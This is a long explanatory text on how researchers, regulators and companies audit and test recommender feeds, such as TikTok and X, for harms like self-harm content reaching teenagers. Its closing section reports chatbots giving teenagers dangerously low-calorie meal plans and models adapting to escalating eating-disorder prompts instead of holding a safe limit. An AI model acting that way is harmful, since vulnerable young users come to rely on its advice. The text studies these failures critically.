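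The question of whether TikTok's For You feed pushes self-harm videos to teenagers is too vague to test as worded. "Self-harm videos" might include stories of recovery, a 13-year-old and a 19-year-old may get very different feeds, and "pushes" means little without a baseline.

### From a vague risk to a test

The DSA's list of risks is even vaguer. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose breaking each risk into scenarios specific enough to test. Auditors start by choosing one product, because TikTok's For You feed, Following page and search suggestions use different recommenders. They also involve people affected by the harm. Someone who has recovered from self-harm might warn that a crude definition of harmful content would include supportive videos. Platforms can make the same mistake, and Meßmer and Degeling suggest a separate scenario in which a platform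 hides such videos.

The auditors then describe the scenario in five parts. This table adapts an example that Meßmer and Degeling drew from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, in which the user was in their early twenties.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected party | An individual TikTok user |
| Characteristics | 15 years old and in a personal crisis |
| Harm | Excessive exposure to videos that describe or show self-harm |
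| Platform's involvement | The recommender behind the For You feed |
| Wider impact | Worse mental health among teenagers |

Finding self-harm videos in a feed does not prove that they made anyone ill, so a test of the feed can't establish the wider impact. It can address the rest of the scenario if the auditors make a few more decisions in advance:

- **Accounts:** They set up 80 accounts registered as 15-year-olds. Half rewatch sad videos, and half watch every video once.
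- **Measure:** They record the next 50 recommendations to each account. Two reviewers, who don't know which group an account belongs to, count the videos that describe or show self-harm, leaving out stories of recovery.
- **Threshold:** They treat exposure as excessive if the share of such videos is at least five percentage points higher in the first group.

The five-point threshold is an arbitrary choice for this example, but choosing it beforehand stops the auditors from adjusting it to fit the results.

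Auditors usually have more scenarios than they can test. They commonly rank them by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity. Meßmer and Degeling object that nobody can objectively determine the probability, and that putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem is almost cynical. They instead sort scenarios into high and normal priority, based on how many people the harm affects, whether it is reversible and what the platform already does about it. Self-harm would be a high priority because it can be irreversible. Two levels won't help much, though, if most scenarios are high priority.

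### What each method can show

The test above is a sock-puppet audit. Other methods would answer different versions of the question.

| Method | What it observes | What it could show about self-harm videos | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | Recommendations to artificial accounts | How the feed responds to a teenage account that rewatches sad videos | Doesn't show how many teenagers behave that way |
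| Scraping | Public pages, which software collects automatically | How many such videos are on TikTok and how many views they have | Doesn't show who saw them |
| Data donation | Records that real users hand over | How many such videos these users saw | Donors may not be typical |
| Browser extension | The feed as it loads on a real user's computer | What these users saw there, and how it differs from another feed | Usually misses phone apps |
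| Code audit | The system's source code | Whether the system has a filter for such videos | Code alone doesn't show what the live system does |

**Sock puppets** allow auditors to control an account's behaviour, and they don't need the platform's cooperation. But auditors can easily overestimate how much data they have, because videos in the same feed tend to resemble one another. A standard correction is

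effective number of videos = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total number of videos, m is the number per account, and ρ measures how alike an account's videos are, from 0 (no more than videos from different accounts) to 1 (identical). Suppose that ρ is 0.1 and that 12% of the videos concern self-harm. Ten accounts with 200 videos each provide only as much information as 96 independent videos, so the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. Forty accounts with 50 videos each also add up to 2,000 videos, but they are worth about 339 independent ones, and the margin falls to 3.5 points. It is therefore better to run more accounts than to record longer feeds.

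**Scraping** can reveal that a platform hosts thousands of self-harm videos, but view counts don't show whether the viewers were adults, teenagers or researchers. Scrapers also miss videos that the platform or the author has deleted, so they may underestimate how many of these videos people saw.

**Data donation** provides evidence about real people. In DataSkop, a project that Meßmer and Degeling describe, volunteers donated data on the videos YouTube recommended to them around the 2021 German election. The organizers recruited through public channels, which reached some groups more easily than others. A bias like this could hide the problem auditors are looking for. If 2% of teenagers have feeds full of self-harm videos but are half as likely as others to donate, they will make up only about 1% of the donors, or five people in a sample of 500. Donated records are also often incomplete,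 and they don't separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices.

**Browser extensions** avoid some of these problems because they can record a feed as it appears and fetch a chronological feed for comparison, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. Researchers could also use one to hide self-harm posts from a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' moods. The other half would keep their normal feeds, so the researchers would need a plan for helping anyone in distress. An extension would also miss what people see on their phones, as in the experiments on political feeds.

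The methods work better together. If sock puppets that linger on sad videos receive many self-harm videos, and donated records show that some real teenagers' feeds look similar, auditors have evidence of both how the recommender responds and how common the problem is. They would still need a code audit to find out which part of the system was responsible.

### Tracing X's feed back to its sources

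Code audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had inspected source code, and that study looked at news apps. X's September 2025 release gave them an opportunity to audit a large recommender, but it has about 615,000 lines of code. Instead of reading all of it, they worked backwards from the finished timeline:

1. Use X's public statements to list the components that it describes as live or recently changed.
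2. Start from the code that assembles the timeline, and follow its connections to those components.
3. Set aside any code that the current product never reaches.
4. Trace each signal back to its source, until the trail either ends within the release or leads outside it.
5. Rate how much of each component an outsider can inspect, and record every point where something is missing.

They rated the components on a scale with four tiers.

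| Tier | What an auditor can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | How the component behaves | The formula that converts an account's reputation score to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | What the component does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers the scores of posts by strangers |
| Interface only | That another system makes a decision, but not how | The service that attaches a language model's labels to posts |
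| Opaque | Little more than the component's name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

"Evergreen" posts get extra routes into X's candidate retrieval, but the release doesn't include the process that chooses them or the criteria it uses.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, points where running code depends on something X did not release. Six are in the interface-only tier, four are opaque and three are parameter-dependent. The dead-ends include the ranking models, the switches that determine which components run, and the production values of the 30 ranking weights. The two least inspectable tiers contain the components that most affect which posts people see and in what order.

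These gaps would prevent an auditor from finding out whether X pushes self-harm posts to teenagers. The 2025 code has filters for gore, adult content, spam and violence, all switched off by default. None of the language model's 13 annotations mentions self-harm by name, but the full set of labels is missing, so one of them may cover it. Five of the 30 missing weights concern how long people look at a post. Without them, the auditor can't tell how strongly the system favors posts that hold a teenager's attention.

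### Why unreachable code matters

A release can contain old code that the product no longer uses. When X rebuilt its For You feed in 2025, it left three pipelines from 2023 in the public code. Bekavac and Mayer found that these pipelines refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 release doesn't define. An auditor who didn't check whether the current feed uses the pipelines could report 36 more undisclosed parameters. X had published all 36, with their default values, in July 2023.

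The check also prevents false claims about what X does today. If an author had a paid blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. It also let their posts reach a stranger without a like or follow from anyone in the stranger's network. Parts of this code are still in the 2025 release, but the current feed doesn't run them. X now passes an author's checkmark status to the ranking model, which could raise or lower a post's score by an amount outsiders can't determine.

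The check follows the connections in the published code, but X may run different code. Bekavac and Mayer therefore make no claims about how often any component acts on real feeds.

### Newer code that the audit does not cover

Bekavac and Mayer published their audit in November 2026, but did not analyse the rewritten system X had released that January. They had started before it came out, and X's help pages still referred to the older code.

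Musk had promised to update the January release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said that such releases give a pretence of transparency, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X has since released much more, including a small trained model in May that outsiders can use to run retrieval and ranking from start to finish. The live service uses a different model, so testing the small one on self-harm posts would not show how X ranks them.

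The August release filled the most obvious gap by including working weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, notes that the weight for a reply had fallen from 13.5 in the 2023 system to 5. X now also publishes a weight for lingering on a post. By Mick's reading of the latest code, a post's score increases by 0.385 times the predicted probability that someone will click on it and stay for at least ten seconds.

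X also published code for its visibility filters and launched a tool that tells users about labels that may limit the reach of their account or posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that the tool provides a downloadable file to people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. Someone who posts about recovering from self-harm could use it to check whether their posts carry such a label. It is less useful to a teenager who wants to know why their feed is full of self-harm posts, because it covers only the user's own account and posts.

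Outsiders still need a way to confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk said that X would release its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that it matches the code X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Some academics saw the ranking code before the August release, but reading the code doesn't show that it matches the live service.

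### The case for secrecy

Platforms have good reasons to keep some information secret. A ranking system is expensive to build, and competitors could copy it. Publishing moderation rules can also help people evade them. If TikTok revealed the exact score at which it hides a self-harm video, someone could keep rewording a caption until the video passed.

The same problem applies to ranking weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned in 2023 that people could use published weights to game the feed. Mick's thread is partly a guide to getting more reach, and advises readers on which actions earn the most points. X responded to some of this behaviour in November 2026 by adding labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards the post's ranking, but it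 is unclear whether that rule is active yet.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some information than for others. Publishing the share of 15-year-olds whose feeds were more than 10% self-harm videos last month would reveal no trade secret and give spammers nothing to exploit. Regulators and approved researchers can also examine sensitive material in confidence. But as Bekavac and Mayer point out, outsiders can't judge from a public release whether each omission was necessary.

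### What the DSA requires

The DSA combines public disclosure with confidential access. Its main duties for very large platforms build on one another, and each would apply to the self-harm question in a different way:

1. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** The platform must assess the risks of its service every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. TikTok would have to consider whether its recommender could lead a vulnerable teenager to self-harm videos.
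2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The platform must take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing the recommender or limiting runs of similar videos.
3. **Independent audit (Article 37).** The platform must pay an outside organization to check each year whether it has met its obligations, including those on risk assessment and mitigation.
4. **A feed without profiling (Article 38).** The platform must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user.
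5. **Access to data (Article 40).** The platform must give regulators and approved researchers data they need to study the risks and the measures against them.

Another provision, Article 27, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them easily.

The feed without profiling can also give auditors a baseline. If two groups of sock puppets behave the same way, but only the group with the personalized feed receives more self-harm videos over time, then personalization is probably responsible. The feed without profiling may still be harmful, because it could promote a popular self-harm video to everyone.

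### What the first audits examined

Meßmer and Degeling worried that auditors would check that a platform had carried out a risk assessment without judging how good it was. They warned of "audit-washing", in which companies use weak audits to look responsible.

Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, examined how the first round of audits assessed recommenders under Articles 27 and 38. The law leaves several important terms undefined, so platforms supplied their own definitions. TikTok described its main parameters as "broad categories of signals", whereas Snap described them as the primary factors that determine the output. Snap took "easily accessible" to mean available to all users, while Pinterest took it to mean reachable with one click, so a setting that takes several clicks to reach could pass an audit under Snap's definition but fail under Pinterest's.

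The tests also varied widely:

- **YouTube:** The auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings.
- **Pinterest:** The auditor examined documents and code to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the main parameters.
- **Facebook:** The auditor appears to have relied on documents and a sample of changes.
- **X:** The auditor had planned substantive tests but did not carry them out, because it lacked the necessary resources.

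Of these, YouTube's audit provides the best evidence that the control works, because the auditor checked the system's output. But a working control doesn't mean that the default feed is safe. TikTok's non-profiled feed could pass a perfect test while its personalized feed showed self-harm videos to a depressed 15-year-old.

Chapman also found little sign that auditors had used the platforms' own data on what users do and experience. For instance, auditors could have asked for tests of whether users can find the controls. Chapman recommends common definitions and minimum standards of evidence, which would also allow comparisons between platforms.

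### Getting data from the platforms

Researchers who want to study self-harm content in teenagers' feeds need data that a platform doesn't publish. Detailed EU rules for requesting it took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply through a national regulator. For TikTok and X, Ireland's regulator decides, because both companies have their EU headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

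If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information, including trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs, so a claim of secrecy should lead to negotiation rather than automatic refusal.

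The request has to be specific. For the self-harm question, researchers could ask TikTok for a random sample of accounts belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds in the EU, with names removed. For each account, they would need the share of recommended videos that concerned self-harm, how long the user watched them, and whether TikTok's safeguards against repetition were active. The sample would avoid the bias in donated data because TikTok would choose the accounts at random. Researchers would still need to check how TikTok had labelled the videos and estimated users' ages.

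It is less clear whether researchers can obtain source code. The DSA does not mention it, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that nothing in the relevant article excludes it. They list what researchers would need to request from X, such as production settings, descriptions of the language model's labels and tests of how a checkmark affects a post's score. X could also help auditors by marking which code is live and updating its public code whenever it changes the real system.

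Platforms must also let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, and X has failed to do so. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, none of which concerned the ranking itself. The breaches were the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, shortcomings in its public archive of adverts, and barriers to researchers' access to data. X's terms of service had barred even eligible researchers from scraping public posts.

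With better access, researchers would learn much more about what teenagers see, but records of the existing feed aren't enough to work out what the same teenagers would have watched if TikTok had ranked the videos differently. That requires an experiment on the live system.

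## Testing a recommender inside the company

A company can test a change to its ranking on recorded data before any user sees it, and then on a random sample of real users. Suppose a short-video platform wants to give more weight to the predicted chance that someone will rewatch a video, because its engineers see rewatching as a sign of enjoyment. The change could improve most feeds but make a few much worse, for example if a depressed teenager rewatches sad videos.

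### Predicting a hidden part of the log

Engineers usually start by hiding part of the log, training the model on the rest, and checking how well it predicts what people watched in the hidden part. Two common measures look at the model's top 20 recommendations for each person:

- **Recall@20** is the share of the hidden videos that appear in the top 20. If someone watched four hidden videos and the top 20 includes three of them, recall is 75%.
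- **nDCG@20** also rewards the model for placing those videos near the top. A video in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the best possible total. If there is only one hidden video, first place earns a score of 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33.

Neither measure reflects whether a video was good for the viewer. If a depressed teenager watched a self-harm video in the hidden part of the log, a model that ranks that video first receives the highest possible score.

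Viewing time doesn't show which videos are unwanted either. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from 7,601 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Each user had flagged at least one video, by reporting it or asking the platform not to recommend it. The share of a video that they watched followed the same pattern for flagged videos as for the rest. A model could therefore get better at predicting viewing time without getting better at avoiding unwanted videos.

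Engineers need data with harm labels to measure harm offline, and most public datasets lack these labels. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) combined 22.9 million film ratings with warnings from a website where people vote on whether a film contains, for example, blood or the death of a parent. They measure how much a recommender amplifies such content relative to each person's own history. If 10% of the films someone has rated contain blood and 15% of the films recommended to them do, the amplification is 50%.

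A platform could do the same with its moderators' labels. But if the old recommender had already filled half of a teenager's history with self-harm videos, a new one that also made them half of its recommendations would have an amplification of 0%.

### Estimating results from the old system's data

A hidden part of the log still contains only videos that the old system chose. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new system would perform by giving more weight to the outcomes that it would produce more often:

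estimated click rate = average of [(new probability ÷ old probability) × click]

The two probabilities are the chances that each system would show the item on that visit, and "click" is 1 or 0.

Suppose the old system showed a cooking video on 1% of visits and a football video on the other 99%. The new system would show each on 50% of visits. The cooking video gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.01 = 50, and the football video gets about 0.5. If people click on each video 10% of the times it is shown, the new system's true click rate is 10%.

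In a log of 100 visits, the cooking video appears about once. The football video gets about ten clicks, which add 5 percentage points to the estimate. If the one person who saw the cooking video clicked on it, that click adds 50 points, so the estimate is 55%. If they didn't, the estimate is 5%. The method gives the right answer on average, but a single click can account for most of any one estimate.

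A larger log reduces the problem. Engineers can also cap the weights, but this introduces a systematic error. With a cap of 10, the estimate in this example would average 6% instead of 10%. Weighting can't supply missing data for items the old system never showed.

Estimating harm is harder because signs of it are rarer than clicks. About 60% of the Kuaishou users flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and the analysis left out everyone who flagged none. A few heavily weighted flags could therefore determine the result. The method also uses responses to what the old system showed, so it can't measure how a teenager would feel after months of a feed the old system never produced.

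Engineers have other ways to look for problems before a live test. Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) describe several in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, a study commissioned by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. In a functional test, engineers write scenarios with known right answers. For example, if an account registered to a 13-year-old has rewatched ten sad videos, it should receive no self-harm videos. Facebook has built a simulation in which bots trained to imitate users interact through the platform's real code, without affecting real people. The bots may not behave like people, especially over long periods.

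### The live test

In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns some users to the new ranking and compares them with users who keep the old one. If the groups are large enough, differences between their members should mostly cancel out.

The engineers choose a main goal, such as more people returning each week, and a set of guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount even if the change achieves that goal. According to Howard and colleagues, a typical large platform monitors dozens or hundreds of metrics, and a change that pushes one past its threshold may need human review. Some of these alarms will be false. If a company checks 200 unrelated metrics at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear to change by chance.

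Safety guardrails require a way to find harmful videos that moderators missed, since they have already removed the ones they caught. A company can use a more accurate classifier that would be too expensive to run on every upload, or pay people to review a sample.

The company can also count users' reports, but these arrive only after people have seen the videos, and their number depends on the app's design. The eSafety Commissioner cites research in which making a "hide post" button easier to find led people to hide more posts but use the "block" and "report" tools less. If the company introduced a new ranking and a button like this together, reports could fall even if people saw just as much harmful content.

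User surveys can detect problems that neither classifiers nor reports pick up. A platform can ask people at random moments about what they just saw, or show them a record of their feed and ask why they watched each video. But a survey average can hide severe harm to a few people. If a change lowers the satisfaction of one user in 1,000 by two points on a ten-point scale, the average falls by only 0.002 points. To detect this, the platform would need to survey more of the users whose feeds changed the most.

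### When the average looks safe

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Suppose a million users each see 100 videos and 0.05% of the views are harmful, for a total of 50,000 harmful views. The table compares two ways they could be distributed.

| | One harmful video each for 50,000 users | 50 harmful videos each for 1,000 users |
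|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all views | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Users who saw any harmful video | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Users whose feed was at least 10% harmful | 0 | 1,000 |

In the second case, half of each affected person's feed is harmful, but the violative view rate is the same in both. The Integrity Institute, a group for people who work on platform safety, has recommended measuring the number of users exposed to harm. On its own, that number would make the second case look 50 times better than the first. Counting the users whose feeds exceed a given share of harmful content reveals the problem.

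Reviewers can measure this without labelling 100 million views. If they check 10,000 random views, they will find about five harmful ones. They can then review the rest of the feeds in which those five appeared, about 500 more videos. They will find nothing else harmful in the first case, while in the second about half of the videos in each feed will be harmful.

Even with the right metric, a small test can miss an increase. If each group has 100,000 users, about 100 people in the control group will have a feed that is half harmful. If the group with the new ranking has 120, the difference could be due to chance. But on a platform with 100 million users, the same increase would affect 20,000 more people. A guardrail should therefore require evidence that any increase is small, not just a failure to find a statistically significant one.

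### Slow harm

Many A/B tests last only a few weeks, which is too short to detect some harms. Suppose 5% of users already have trouble with compulsive use, and the new ranking raises that share by 0.1 percentage points a month. After two weeks, a group of 100,000 users with the new ranking would have about 50 extra cases, but two groups of that size would typically differ by about 100 cases through chance alone. After a year, the group would have about 1,200 extra cases, which would be easy to detect.

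A long-term holdout is a random group that keeps the old ranking for months or years after everyone else has switched. The long duration mattered when Facebook compared feeds with and without certain quality terms, because a short-term gain in use eventually became a loss. The analysis has to include people who quit, because if the users whom a change harms most leave, the average among those who remain may improve.

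Holdouts can also be dangerous. If a company withholds a safety improvement from a random group to measure its effect, that group remains exposed to the harm. Chase Nasca, a teenager who died by suicide, was reportedly in TikTok's control group for protections against repeated harmful content. A company can reduce this risk by excluding minors from the holdout and deciding in advance what evidence would end the test.

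### When the two groups affect each other

An A/B test assumes that one group's ranking doesn't affect the other group. But both versions of the recommender often train on the same log, so each learns from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, found evidence of the bias in a test on a global recommender with millions of users. The new version boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with the content boosted elsewhere was higher where users had previously consumed more of the same content as users in the boosted countries. The unchanged version had apparently learned from the new version's users.

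The same mechanism could hide a safety problem. If the new ranking starts recommending self-harm videos that depressed teenagers rewatch, the old ranking may learn to recommend them too. Exposure would then rise in both groups, and the difference between the groups would understate the harm.

Sharing data can even make the worse system win the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers a simple system that always shows the item with the best results so far. On its own, this system can get stuck on a mediocre item because it never tries the others again. A system that sometimes experiments does better in the long run but loses some clicks by showing poor items. If the two share data, the first system learns from those experiments without losing those clicks, so it wins the test. If the company then gives it to everyone, the experiments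 stop and it can get stuck again.

Li and colleagues prove that this reversal happens when the worse system experiments too little. When that system experiments too much, the test still picks the right winner. They suggest watching the platform's overall results as the company gradually gives the apparent winner to more users. If those results get worse, the test may have picked the wrong system.

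Companies can also design tests that limit the sharing, but each design has a cost:

- **Separate training data:** Each version learns only from its own users. Both have less data, which may harm one more than the other.
- **Separate users and items:** Each group can see only its own half of the videos. This separates the groups further but gives each system less to recommend.
- **Clusters of similar users:** The company assigns whole clusters to one version or the other, so that most of the relevant data stays within a group. This works only as well as the clusters match the real flow of information.
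- **Alternating periods:** Everyone gets one version and then the other. Effects of the first version can carry over into the second period.

None of these designs fully captures how creators would adapt to a new ranking.

### A guarantee on unwanted recommendations

Instead of only measuring unwanted recommendations, a company can try to limit them. De Toni and colleagues propose doing this with conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a cut-off. Their filter removes videos whose score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the company uses a calibration set, meaning past data in which it knows which videos people flagged. It picks the lowest threshold for which

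[n ÷ (n + 1)] × average unwanted share + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of users in the calibration set, and α is the highest acceptable share of unwanted recommendations. If α is 1% and n is 999, the average unwanted share in the calibration set can be at most about 0.9%. With only 99 users it would have to be zero, because the allowance for the small sample is itself 1%.

The method guarantees that the unwanted share for new users will be at most α on average, however bad the ranking model is. Its main assumptions are that new users resemble those in the calibration set and that raising the threshold never increases the unwanted share. The second can fail, since removing a harmless video from a list of ten with one unwanted video raises the share from 10% to 11%. A company can fix this by using, for each threshold, the highest share found at that threshold or any higher one.

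A strict filter may leave too few videos to fill the feed, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the person has already seen and not flagged. People occasionally flag a video only on the second viewing, which broke the guarantee in one of their tests. Excluding videos the person had skipped the first time restored the guarantee.

The tests used data from 5,657 Kuaishou users and four different scoring models. With suitable replacements, the share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the target for every model. But recall fell because the filter also removed videos that people would have watched, and eliminating unwanted videos entirely meant removing or replacing every recommendation. Replacing videos preserved more of the ranking's quality than removing them, although showing people the same videos repeatedly could narrow their feeds.

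The guarantee applies to an average across users, so it has the same weakness as the violative view rate. In the example with 1,000 badly affected users, the average harmful share is 0.05%, so a target of 0.1% would be met without removing any videos. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each person who has provided enough data. But the method can only limit what people flag, and a teenager with an eating disorder may never flag the videos that make it worse.

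### What regulators ask for

The eSafety Commissioner advises companies to keep testing their recommenders, test every change, and optimize for qualities such as diversity and authoritativeness as well as engagement. It also warns of cumulative harm, which is a reason to measure whole feeds.

Ofcom gives more specific advice in a June 2026 draft of its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which includes amendments not yet in force. The advice covers companies that test recommenders on live users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism and encouraging suicide. These companies should count the items identified as illegal after complaints made during each test, and record how many times each item appeared and how many people saw it. The test should last long enough for complaints to arrive. Companies should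 also log the results and the version they chose, and staff should consult the log before making later changes.

These figures would not distinguish the two cases in the prevalence example. Suppose 50 harmful videos are each shown once to 1,000 people. The figures for each video are the same whether all 50 reached the same 1,000 people or each reached a different 1,000. Ofcom's list is a minimum, so a company could also count how many harmful videos each person saw.

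In March 2026, Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, demanding that they stop testing new products on children and assess the risks of significant updates before release. Stopping these tests protects children from experiments but makes it harder to predict how a change will affect them. Companies would have to rely on offline tests, artificial accounts and results from adults, and then monitor children's feeds closely after release.

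According to Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), the companies behind five of the services agreed to notify the regulator when they complete risk assessments for significant changes. TikTok said it would do so where required. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their children's feeds were already safe and made no new commitments on feed safety. Ofcom has used its legal powers to demand that Meta, TikTok and YouTube explain how they detect harmful content and keep children from seeing it.

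### What companies leave unpublished

Howard and colleagues found in 2023 that companies largely chose for themselves which safety metrics to publish. Meta reported the share of views that went to rule-breaking content, while TikTok reported the share of removed videos that it took down before anyone watched them. Twitter sorted removed posts by how often people had seen them. None of these figures measures how many people had feeds full of harmful content.

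Regulators don't always get much more detail. Ofcom's December 2025 review found that many companies' risk assessments said little about how they test their safety systems, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. Tech Policy Press noted that an earlier draft of Ofcom's children's code did not appear to require companies to submit or publish specific metrics. The EU's audit duties give regulators and auditors another way to get this information, but the public sees only part of it.

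Companies rarely publish their guardrail thresholds, the results of individual A/B tests, or the safer versions they rejected. A company could release some of this without revealing how its ranking works. For the rewatching change, it could publish how long the test lasted, how many users took part, and how many in each group had feeds at least 10% harmful.

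## How recommender failures differ from those of language models

Companies that make chatbots regularly publish safety test results, and they can run many of these tests without users. Such tests would miss much of what goes wrong with recommenders. People who compare chatbots and recommenders usually point to four differences, which the table illustrates with the example of a 15-year-old who wants to lose weight.

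| | Video feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the teenager receives | Existing videos | A newly written answer |
| Where a problem shows | In the mix of videos over days or weeks | In a single answer |
| What sets the system going | Opening the app | A question |
| What the system learns from | Behaviour that its own recommendations helped to cause | Mostly text collected before its release |

Every row has exceptions, and in some rows they leave only a difference of degree.

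### One teenager, two systems

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly TikTok's feed responds to a new interest. An automated account searched for fitness videos and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those about fitness and skipping the rest. Fitness videos made up 38% of that feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

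Most fitness videos are harmless, and some would help a teenager who wants to exercise more. The harm comes from extreme dieting videos and from repetition. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had experienced eating disorders. One participant described hearing someone's weight-loss story, after which "you move on to the next video and it's the same again".

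Ayşe Betül Bilen, a health scientist at Istanbul Atlas University, and coauthors tested chatbots on the same interest (Gizmodo, *AI chatbots are giving teens absolutely terrible diet advice*). They asked five free chatbots for three-day meal plans for four imaginary 15-year-olds, two overweight and two obese, which produced 60 daily plans (RTTNews, *Study finds AI chatbots recommend low calorie diets for teenagers*). The plans were about 700 calories a day too low, and 41–45% of the energy came from fat, while dietitians recommended 30–35% (Nutrition Insight, *AI-generated dietary advice risks teens’ nutrient intake and may trigger eating disorders*). HealthDay's *AI generated meal plans for dieting teens could be harmful* (2026) compares the calorie shortfall to skipping a meal every day. Newer models may do better.

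A dietitian could see the mistake in any one of these plans, but someone shown only one workout video couldn't tell that the feed contained 75 others.

### Selecting and composing

A recommender can show only what is in its catalogue. If no video on the platform promotes a particular dangerous diet, the feed can't promote it either, whereas a chatbot can write a plan that nobody has ever proposed. This difference affects how companies fix mistakes. A platform can remove a dangerous video from every feed by deleting it. A chatbot has no stored copy of the bad plan to delete, so its maker has to retrain the model, change its instructions or filter its answers, and then check whether a differently worded question still produces the plan.

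Language models can also over-expose some items. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that language models favour items that their training text mentions often. It also describes a study in which names associated with the Black community led a chatbot to suggest cheaper restaurants. If a chatbot gives much the same meal plan to every teenager who asks, that plan can reach as many people as a hit video, but it has no public view count to show how widely it has spread.

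Feeds can also spread fabrications. In that case the person who made the video supplied the falsehood and the recommender supplied the audience.

### How much harm fits in one answer

A single item in a feed can do terrible harm. According to the complaint in the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), TikTok's recommendations showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to make themselves pass out. She tried it and died. A reviewer could have seen the danger from that video alone, without analyzing several weeks of her feed.

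An evaluator can see the chatbot's error in a single meal plan, but one day on that plan would do most teenagers no harm. The danger comes from following it for weeks, so measuring the damage also requires studying behaviour over time.

Long conversations can also go wrong gradually. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which tested TikTok with teenage accounts in 2022, later tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers. Education Week (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave a restrictive diet plan to one who mentioned an eating disorder. The testers counted 638 harmful responses, and ChatGPT followed 47% of them by encouraging more of the same behaviour. In *Why chatbots give dangerous advice to people with eating disorders*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) gave language models increasingly dangerous prompts based on cues clinicians had identified. The models tended to adapt to the user instead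 of keeping to a safe limit.

The tenth message of a harmful conversation with a chatbot might seem unremarkable on its own, just as a moderator might approve each video in a harmful feed. The contrast between language models, whose harms appear in single answers, and recommenders, whose harms appear in long patterns, is therefore one of degree. It applies much more to a chatbot used for isolated questions than to one that a teenager talks to every night.

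### Requests and refusals

If a teenager asks a chatbot for a starvation diet, the model can refuse, explain why and suggest someone to talk to. A feed receives no such request. The platform can leave out a video that might be harmful, but the teenager won't notice that it's missing or learn why.

In a feed, it is the user who does the refusing. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, although people have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu to find it. Kaplan and colleagues tested the button by copying the viewing history of an account that had watched cooking videos. The copies then behaved in different ways over the next 200 videos:

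| Behaviour | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button worked well, even though the account watched each unwanted video before pressing the button. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, it worked better than skipping in ten and made no significant difference in the other five.

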